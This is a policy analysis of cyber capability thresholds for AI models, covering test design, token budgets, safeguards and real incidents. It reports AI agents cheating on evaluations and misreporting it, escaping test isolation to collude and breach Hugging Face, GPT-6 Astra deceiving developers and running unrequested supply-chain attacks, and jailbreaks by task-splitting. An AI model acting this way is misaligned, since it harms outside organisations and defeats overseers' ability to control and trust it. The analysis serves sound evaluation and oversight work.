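An agency can weigh the two possible mistakes against each other, much as a company does when it adds safeguards before it is sure they are needed. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, C_missed the cost of letting a dangerous model escape review, and C_false the cost of reviewing a harmless one. Skipping the review has an expected cost of p × C_missed, while holding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. The agency should therefore review the model when:

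p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If a missed trigger is 19 times as bad as a false one, the cut-off is a 1/(1 + 19), or 5%, probability of harm. The agency should then review a model that is 94% likely to be harmless, because its 6% probability of harm is above the cut-off.

To apply this rule to the range, suppose that a model is dangerous if its true success rate is above 50%, and that the agency thought every success rate equally likely before the test.

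| Successes in 10 attempts | 95% interval | Chance that the true rate is above 50% | Review at a 5% cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6–51% | 3% | No |
| 3 | 11–60% | 11% | Yes |
| 6 | 31–83% | 73% | Yes |
| 8 | 49–94% | 97% | Yes |

Under these assumptions, the agency should review both versions of Mythos Preview, although it can't be confident that either is above 50%. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the cut-off would be 50%, and only the newer version would need a review.

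The ratio of 19 to 1 is a political judgment about how many false alarms to accept for each missed danger, and no test could supply it. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to make judgments about acceptable risk. The formula also assumes that a review catches every dangerous model. If it catches only half of them, each review prevents half as much harm, and the cut-off rises to about 9.5%. If more than four models a year exceed 5%, the small country's office would have to examine those with the highest probabilities and let the rest go, or hire more staff.

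### Leaving room for growth

A model just below the threshold in January may have a successor well above it by June. If the best time horizon doubles every 4.7 months and an agency tests every six months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(6/4.7), or about 2.4, between tests. The agency therefore needs a warning line at 1/2.4, or about 41%, of the threshold. For an eight-hour threshold, that is about 3 hours and 18 minutes. A developer whose model passes the line would start preparing safeguards, and the agency would test that developer's next model early. Google DeepMind's alert threshold has a similar purpose.

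The margin depends heavily on the growth rate. In November 2025, when AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, the same calculation would have put the warning line at 59% of the threshold. Three months later, the new estimate of 4.7 months would have moved it to 41%. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and if the doubling time is now four months, the line should be at 35%. The agency could instead test every three months, which would put the line at 64% with a doubling time of 4.7 months. Testing more often is better protection than lowering the line, because it flags fewer harmless models and leaves less time for the trend to change unnoticed.

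This calculation works for time horizons, which have no upper limit, but not for percentage scores, since a model that solves 60% of a benchmark can't double its score.

### Retesting and replacing tests

Regular testing can miss changes made to a model after submission, such as the later training that seems to have improved Mythos Preview. An agency's decision should therefore apply to a particular version, and the developer should have to resubmit the model after further training. New tools or a larger computing budget can also improve a model's results, so they are reasons to retest.

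Tests also become less useful as models improve. Murray and colleagues wanted benchmarks for their nine scenarios that models had not yet mastered, that the field respected, and that resembled steps in a real attack, with fixed scoring rules and tasks ranked by difficulty. They looked at two dozen and used only Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The best Cybench score they worked with was 55%, but within months the leading models were solving every task they attempted. Estimates based on Cybench are now the same for every leading model, and a better model would not change them.

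An agency that replaces a test needs an equivalent cut-off for the new one, which it can find by running the same models on both. If models that solve about 30 of the 50 old exercises solve about 12 of 40 new ones, then 12 is the equivalent cut-off. The best time to do this is while current models still score near the old cut-off. AISI's token limit helps keep its results comparable over time. In its July study of open-weight models, AISI used 70 of its 96 short tasks so that it could include older results.

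Attack scenarios also become outdated. Murray and colleagues give the example of the ransomware group Cl0p, which used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files but now increasingly just steals them. A threshold based on encryption would measure a skill that such attackers no longer need.

### When open-weight models catch up

In July 2026 AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber skill. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI calls this gap preparation time, because defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar skill without safeguards. The 30-day review in the US order would take up a seventh to a quarter of a 4-to-7-month gap.

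The estimate depends on the test. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the ranges it was closer to Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on "The Last Ones" it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. The headline figure therefore makes DeepSeek's model look better on longer attacks than it is. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

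AISI also warned that the result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview. If the same gap applied, an open-weight model would match it between August and November 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, was still significantly below the latest leading models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

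Once anyone can download a model that meets a threshold, an agency has to decide whether to raise the threshold. One reason to raise it is that delaying a closed model prevents little harm if attackers already have an equally good one. For existing dangers such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues think it is usually better to count only the risk that AI adds. Amazon's threshold does this by counting only the help a model gives beyond what other public research and tools provide. Raising the threshold would also free the small country's office to examine stronger models.

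But Koessler and colleagues warn that when models are compared with their rivals, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The threshold might then rise year after year, with each increase looking harmless while the total damage from attacks kept growing.

An agency can avoid much of this by raising the threshold only for open-weight models that people can already download. Nobody can recall those models, whereas a rival can still withdraw its closed model or give it better safeguards. The agency should first run the same tests on both kinds of model, since an open-weight model that matches a closed one on short tasks may fall well behind in a long attack. It should also warn hospitals, banks and other likely targets when the open-weight model is released, because attackers can then use that level of skill without safeguards.

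This policy requires the agency to review open-weight models before release as well. Otherwise a developer that used an exemption like the one reported in the US framework would avoid review and also raise the threshold for every other company.

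## How far does a score depend on how the test is run?

A model can score above a threshold in one set of tests and below it in another, because its score depends on the testers' choices as well as its skill. Testers decide how much computing the model gets, how many attempts it gets, which tools it has, whether its safeguards are on, and what counts as a success. The computing budget alone can change a score by as much as a year of progress in the models would.

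### Computing budget

An agent stops when it reaches its token limit, and testers then record a failure even if it was about to succeed. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models had an 80% time horizon of about two hours on the institute's short cyber tasks with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. If a government set its cut-off at eight hours, these models would be well below it with the smaller budget and well above it with the larger one. If the time horizon doubled every 4.7 months, the same increase would take about 13 months of progress.

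Both figures are rough estimates from fitted curves. AISI's longest task takes a human 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate extends the curve beyond any task in the suite.

The token budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving. Over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of a large budget. If horizons double every 4.7 months at the lower budget, they double about every 2.9 months at the higher one. An agency that tests every six months would then have to set its warning line at about 24% of the threshold, instead of 41%. If it kept the same low budget for years, its tests would measure less and less of what new models can do.

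Token limits affect long tasks most. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. No model it tested could finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 20-hour attack on a company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that Claude Mythos Preview couldn't carry out the attack.

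Even AISI's larger token budgets may be too small. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave ten models up to 50 million tokens for each of 71 short cyber tasks, and all ten were still improving at the limit. On "The Last Ones", three of the five models they tested were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and Mythos Preview at a high one. A score that is still rising at the limit is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

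More computing doesn't always raise scores much. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing software, nearly doubling the budget added only 0.3 percentage points. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see if it works. Cyber scores therefore probably depend more on the budget than scores in fields where feedback is slow or unclear.

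*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study by AISI and the testing company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget raised success rates by about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. If each doubling in that range added the same number of points, the model would pass a 20% cut-off at about 14 million tokens.

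A government can afford large budgets. At the 50-million limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Running each of 71 tasks five times would cost about $3,550 at that average, though newer models may cost more. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool that saves money by ending a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

The right budget depends on the purpose of the test. To compare models, an agency should give them all the same spending limit, even a low one. To judge how dangerous a model is, it should allow at least as much as an attacker could easily pay, and many criminals could afford $60. Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that work. If ten attempts cost $20 each and two succeed, the cost per success is $100. An agency could compare this figure with what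 a gang would expect to earn from an attack.

### The number of attempts

A model with a 20% chance of completing an exercise in one attempt has a 67% chance of completing it at least once in five independent attempts. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success in a single attempt. If the cut-off is 50%, this model is below it when testers report the average attempt and above it when they report the best of five. OpenAI reported the best of five for Astra on ExploitBench.

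A threshold could also depend on whether a model has ever completed an attack. UK AISI and CAISI found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, a tester who made five attempts would have had a 59% chance of seeing no success.

The best of several attempts is the more relevant measure when an attacker can fail unnoticed and try again, but the success rate of a single attempt matters more when a failure would alert the defenders.

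Testers must also decide whether a model can submit more than one answer within an attempt. On five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions raised scores by 6 to 17 percentage points. Telling the model whether each answer was correct clearly raised scores further on two of the five benchmarks. In the cyber tests, the models always learned whether they had succeeded. That is realistic for an attacker who can see that an exploit has worked, but less so for one who has to guess which stolen file is valuable.

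### Tools and surrounding software

The software around a model passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output and manages the model's memory. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI's software replaces older parts of a long run with a summary. Without something like this, a model might not be able to make much use of 50 million tokens. AISI and Irregular couldn't say precisely how much of the improvement at larger budgets came from the software and how much from the models.

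Testers use different tools, which makes their results hard to compare. For example, OpenAI and Irregular reached conflicting findings on whether Astra can break into hardened targets.

The same model can also perform differently depending on who hosts it. This is a particular risk with open-weight models, which many companies host and testers may run themselves. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), warns that some hosts limit how much text a model can read, and some store its parameters less precisely to save computing power. It advises testers to compare early results with published scores and investigate any large differences.

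Internet access is harder to decide on. A real attacker would have it, so a test without it may underestimate the model. But people publish solutions to many hacking exercises, and a model that is online can look them up. CAISI found that two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, had done this on Cybench, the set of 40 competition tasks. Testers can avoid this by allowing internet access only for private tasks, whose solutions nobody has posted.

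### Safeguards on or off

A test with the safeguards off measures what a model can do, while a test with them on measures what a user can get from it. Suppose a model solves 34 of the 50 exercises with its safeguards off, in the small country where the cut-off is 30. If the safeguards stop nine in ten attempts at misuse, an ordinary user would get it to solve only three or four. Both results are correct, but only the first puts the model above the cut-off.

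The US order sets its threshold on capability, so the natural test is to run the model without safeguards. This is also the relevant test if someone might steal the model or bypass its safeguards, or if the developer plans to lift them for selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

A test with safeguards on is more useful for deciding whether the public should have access to a model, but only if the testers try hard to get around the safeguards. Otherwise, the test shows only what a user can get by asking once, and a determined attacker will keep trying. The International Network advises testers to record any methods they used to bypass safeguards and their effects.

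An agency could learn more by running both tests. The gap between the scores indicates how much harm the safeguards prevent, and so how much could result from a jailbreak like the one that made US officials worry about Anthropic's Fable 5 in June.

Official testers mostly measure capability. When UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with American closed models, they disabled the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. AISI's *Incident Report* also describes testing models with some safety filters disabled and with open internet access.

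Testers often turn off only some of a model's safeguards. They can remove system-level safeguards, such as filters on requests and answers, because these are separate from the model. Refusal training changes the model itself, so it may still refuse a task after the filters are removed. If testers count that refusal as a failure without checking why it happened, they will underestimate what the model can do.

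### Contamination and faulty tasks

When a model's training data included a task or its solution, its score partly measures memory, as with the old browser flaw in Astra's training data. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because outsiders seldom know exactly what was in the training data, and a correct answer looks the same whether it was memorized or worked out.

Testers can reduce the risk that a model saw the tasks in training by keeping tasks private or writing new ones after training ends. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, has started a voluntary program that tests models on data they have not seen. According to Defense One (2026), the program begins with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't yet help with cyber thresholds.

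A model can also come across answers during the test. When CAISI staff reviewed old test records, they found that they had accidentally left the solution to one Cybench task in a file that models could read. Such leaks can make a score misleading even when the task is new.

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman estimated how often problems like these affected CAISI's results. On Cybench, at least 0.3% of runs succeeded because the model found the answer online. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications, at least 4.8% of runs succeeded because of a fault in the scoring. The model was supposed to exploit a particular flaw, but in some tasks it could pass by overloading the server until it crashed. These rates come from models released by 2025, and newer models may be better at finding such shortcuts.

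Even at a rate of 4.8%, the faults could distort scores because they were concentrated in a few tasks. CAISI used only 15 tasks in this test, and several models found unintended solutions to the same ones. Each task is worth 6.7 percentage points, so three faulty tasks could raise a model's score by as much as 20 points. A faulty task can also lower a score, if the scoring program rejects a correct solution or the software the task needs won't run. CVE-Bench's designers have since closed several loopholes, so scores from before and after the repair aren't directly comparable.

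### Scoring and cheating

Even when a task works properly, testers have to decide how much credit to give for partial success. UK AISI and CAISI scored Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, which gives marks for each stage of an exploit. Kimi K3 did not produce a full exploit for any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so for 20 on average. It would therefore meet a threshold set at 30%, but not one that required at least one full exploit.

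How cheating is scored can make a much bigger difference. In June 2026 METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on general software tasks. These tasks don't measure skill at cyberattacks, but cyber tests have the same scoring problem. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test included over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

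METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes extracted hidden information about the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
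|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

If the threshold were 40 hours, or one working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below it by the first method and above it by the other two. The second method's interval runs from less than two working days to about five and a half working years, which is too wide to be useful to a regulator. Transformer notes that the 11.3-hour figure would make GPT-5.6 Sol roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February.

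METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and other test scores from OpenAI, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. That conclusion is reasonable, but it relies partly on evidence from the model's developer. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

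Each way of counting cheats has a weakness. Counting them all as failures can understate a model's skill, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly. Counting them as successes gives a model credit for days of engineering when it only found the answer. Leaving them out removed all of METR's data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The best solution, if there is time, is to close the loophole and run the task again.

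Cheating on a cyber test is also evidence of capability, because getting past the restrictions on a computer system is close to the skill the test is meant to measure. An agency should therefore report cheating separately and calculate the score twice, once counting cheats as failures and once counting them as successes. If the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, the agency should treat the result as uncertain and lean towards a review.

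Cheating is common in cyber tests too. AISI found that every model it had checked for cheating attempted it, and that models did not reliably report it when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates for five models, from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. If all of GPT-5.4's cheating runs had succeeded, counting them as failures would lower its score by about 14 percentage points.

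The cheating rates also cast doubt on close comparisons between models. GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4% of runs, 3.6 percentage points more than Mythos Preview, and led it by only 2.8 points on AISI's expert tasks. These figures may come from different runs, so they don't prove that cheating produced the lead. But the lead is too small to mean much unless AISI explains how it scored runs with cheating.

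Models sometimes recognise that they are in a test and may behave differently there, which is a further reason for caution about any score.

### What a testing protocol would fix in advance

A protocol is the full set of rules for running and scoring a test. The International Network recommends that testers record most of the choices above. Its guide does not formally cover tests of agents, which cyber thresholds mostly depend on, but the Network says many of the guide's practices apply to them. CAISI has been working on more general American guidance, and in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* it invited comments on a first draft until 31 March 2026.

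An agency setting a threshold would need to settle at least seven things before it sees any results. British and American government testers already publish information on each of them, though not for every test.

| Item | What to fix in advance | What official testers have published |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact copy, and when further training requires a retest | AISI distinguishes the two versions of Mythos Preview |
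| Computing budget | The token limits, and which one decides the result | AISI gives its limits and now tests at several |
| Tools | Agent software, internet access, source code and helper agents | AISI describes its agent software and feedback in research papers |
| Safeguards | Which ones are off, and whether to test again with them on | UK AISI and CAISI stated that system-level safeguards were off for the American models they compared with Kimi K3 |
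| Attempts | How many, and whether the average or the best counts | AISI usually gives the number of attempts |
| Cheating | How to detect it and how to score it | AISI and CAISI have published rates for some tests |
| Uncertainty | The type of interval, and what happens if it includes the cut-off | UK AISI and CAISI gave 95% intervals for Kimi K3's ExploitBench score |

AISI published the range between the best and worst runs on "The Last Ones", along with the number of runs at each token budget. For Claude Opus 4.5, AISI averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million, so the results are less certain at the larger budget, where long attacks become possible.

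Publishing the test settings with a result is useful, but fixing them beforehand is a stronger safeguard. A tester who already knows that a model passes at 50 million tokens and fails at 10 million can choose the limit that gives the result they prefer. The International Network considers it best practice for testers to write down and approve their plan before testing.

The network also advises testers to adjust their instructions and settings on one group of tasks and report results from a separate group, typically 20 to 30% of the total. Otherwise the setup may fit the tested tasks too closely and give too high a score. This is difficult for AISI's six longest tasks, because the second group would contain only one or two.

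The US government did not appear to have published a protocol for its classified process by early December 2026. CAISI was reportedly told in June to stop publishing its assessments, but its joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out in July, so the instruction may have had exceptions or may not have applied to Chinese models. The tasks themselves should stay secret because developers could otherwise train on them. But the government could publish its token limit, the number of attempts and its rule on cheating without revealing any answers, and developers could then run comparable tests before they submit a model.

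## Does a high score mean that a model can do serious harm?

A high score on a realistic cyber test is good evidence that a model can break into some real systems, but much weaker evidence of how much damage would follow. In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents obtained credentials and some private data, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

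### What test networks leave out

People who think scores overstate the danger often object that cyber ranges are too easy. "The Last Ones", the simulated company network that Claude Mythos Preview solved in April, was small and weakly defended. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Zero Energy imitates a research company with three separately administered networks and security software on each machine. AISI did not plant a route through it, so a model has to find its own.

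On 1 December AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released about two weeks earlier, had solved the range. The success counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
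|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The objection is weaker than it was in April, but part of it still holds. Zero Energy had no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder during those 15 hours and shut it out. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems from the start. But the range lacked the neglected old equipment that makes many real networks easier to attack.

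Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advised on the range, said the results did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he thought the range might be more secure than many live corporate networks. The result is therefore most worrying for organisations that don't monitor their networks around the clock.

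### Other obstacles for an attacker

An attacker needs more than technical skill. A ransomware gang has to choose a victim that can pay, get into its network, evade its defenders, negotiate a ransom and launder the money. If a model makes one of these steps much easier but a different step limits the gang, the number of successful attacks may barely change.

Safeguards are a further obstacle, because ordinary customers can't use the version of a model that AISI tests. But they slow attackers down more than they stop them. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that AISI's testers needed several hours to find a general way around a model's safety rules, up from minutes for the previous generation. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.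 Several hours of expert work might deter a casual attacker, but it wouldn't deter a state.

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of models like Mythos Preview. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models. The models' filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. The company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, instead and did in hours what would usually take days.

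### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws in their own products. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

The best-documented results come from Firefox. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* confirms the widely reported figure of 271 flaws fixed in version 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Anthropic says this is more than ten times what Mozilla found in version 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla had also become much better at directing the models and filtering their output, so the increase is not due only to the change of model.

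An attacker normally has to combine several flaws to get through Firefox's layers of defence, so the 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found are not 271 ways to take over a computer. Mozilla rates a flaw as high severity based on the kind of crash it causes, and usually doesn't build an exploit to check whether an attacker could use it. In its logs, Mozilla saw the models repeatedly try to escape the browser's sandbox by a route that an earlier redesign had closed.

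The results for open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, are less encouraging. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws and 62.4% to be as serious as that rating implied. But of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers by 22 May, only 75 had a fix. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

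The backlog was still large nearly five months into the project. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, out of 26,153 findings that the company claimed. Among findings with severity ratings from both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, which Garrity could not reconcile with the ledger. His employer, VulnCheck, sells vulnerability data and so has an interest in the subject, but anyone can check his counts. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, also found something "fishy" about the May figures and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details.

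TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) quotes Mozilla's technology chief, Bobby Holley, as saying that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". That is plausible for Mozilla, where over 100 people contributed code to the effort. The organisation fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. A project with two volunteers can't do that, and an attacker might independently find any flaw it leaves unrepaired. Other people do find the same flaws; Garrity lists 18 that someone had repaired before Anthropic reported them.

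### Why a score can be too low

Tests stop where many real attacks would only be starting. A model completes the Zero Energy test when it recovers one administrator's scrambled password, but a real intruder would go on to steal or destroy something. AISI describes its results as a minimum and thinks better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could improve them.

Most tests also score one agent at a time, while an attacker with enough money can run hundreds. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. Agents that share their findings could do better still.

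A benchmark also tests whether a model can exploit particular flaws, while an attacker can use any flaw, or a password that someone has left online. A model can therefore fail its assigned task and still break into a company, as agents did at Hugging Face.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 real flaws. The benchmark included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep them offline and apart from each other, but they reached the internet, exchanged messages and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face.

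*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it into passing them. The three investigators, from METR and the research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

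OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. Some GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Other agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. None of this improved their scores, because OpenAI's scorer did not include the check they were trying to bypass.

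Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace the stolen credentials, but found that its published software was clean. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it was still checking whether the agents had reached any partner or customer data. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on other outside services.

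The breach is strong evidence that AI agents can compromise a real company without a person directing them. It also suggests that test scores can miss much of this ability. Of the tasks the agents discussed with each other, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. An unsolved benchmark task counts as evidence that a model is less dangerous, but here the unsolved tasks led to the attack. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone, whereas ExploitGym is meant to score each agent separately.

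GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on the Zero Energy range, yet its agents took part in breaking into a real company. They had help from many other agents and used login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet.

Fortune (2026) reported that the agents took about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, most of which failed. Failed actions matter to an attacker mainly when someone notices them, and Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack only after the agents had moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

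The agents had reduced safeguards and used an exceptional amount of computing power, so the breach does not show that a criminal could do the same with a public model. It is also a poor guide to how much damage a hostile attacker would do, because the agents were looking for information about a test. The limited harm may be due to their aims rather than a lack of skill. A gang with the same access could have tried to delete data or demand a ransom.

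### Other tests that reached real organisations

Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own cyber evaluations. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed public and non-public files.

AISI had an incident of its own, which it called "possible, sustained, and new." Its testers found 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets on the internet in 122 attempts at a set of cyber ranges. None of the actions succeeded, and AISI knew of no real-world harm. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of the 19. The software developer Simon Willison says that most of the others came from Claude Mythos 5.

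AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off their cyber filters, so Willison found it entirely unsurprising that they attacked real systems. The instructions named the simulated networks as targets and ruled out several other systems, but apparently weren't entirely clear about what the agents were allowed to do on the internet. The incident is therefore weaker evidence that the agents tend to ignore limits than it would be if AISI had clearly forbidden the attacks. It is also weak evidence of capability, because the attacks failed.

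### Attacks with people behind them

Test incidents are weak evidence about misuse because no human attacker chose the targets. The best-known case with a human attacker is the espionage campaign that Anthropic says it detected in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the Chinese group behind it used Claude against about 30 organisations. The attackers reportedly got around Claude's safeguards by dividing the work into innocent-looking steps and presenting it as authorised security testing.

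Critics soon questioned Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some security researchers called the account exaggerated or even "made up". Dan Tentler, a founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs that would confirm it (PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*). Anthropic's own examples gave critics some support, because they showed that Claude sometimes invented findings and produced obviously invalid credentials (Live Science).

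The claim that attackers used Claude in this way is credible, since Anthropic had little to gain from admitting that a foreign state had misused its product, although the story also advertised how capable the product was. The 80 to 90% figure is harder to assess without the logs. Even if it is right, it doesn't measure how much the model contributed to the attackers' success. The group would still need a human expert if someone had to correct the model's mistakes and choose what to do next.

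A more recent attack, in late November 2026, did far more visible harm. It disabled online services at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, and British officials and the press described it as AI-assisted. On 1 December, millions of claimants were without many of those services for a fifth day, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The government had not named the attacker. Nobody can tell whether a cyber threshold would have covered the model the attackers used without knowing which model it was and what it did for them.

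### Two models above the same threshold

A capability threshold would also miss differences in how models behave once they have the skill. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are both above OpenAI's High threshold, though only Astra is above Critical. In September, AISI tested how often the models would carry out an unrequested supply-chain attack, which involves hiding malicious code in software that other people will install. Astra completed the attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

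Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes how Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI then rewrote the instructions to prohibit everything except a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

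These percentages reflect both willingness and skill, because a model has to attempt an attack and then succeed at it. For example, if both models had tried in 40% of runs, and Astra had succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in about 16%, their completion rates would match the ones AISI reported even if they were equally willing. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned activities more often than the older models, so willingness probably explains some of the gap. Counting attempts would show how much.

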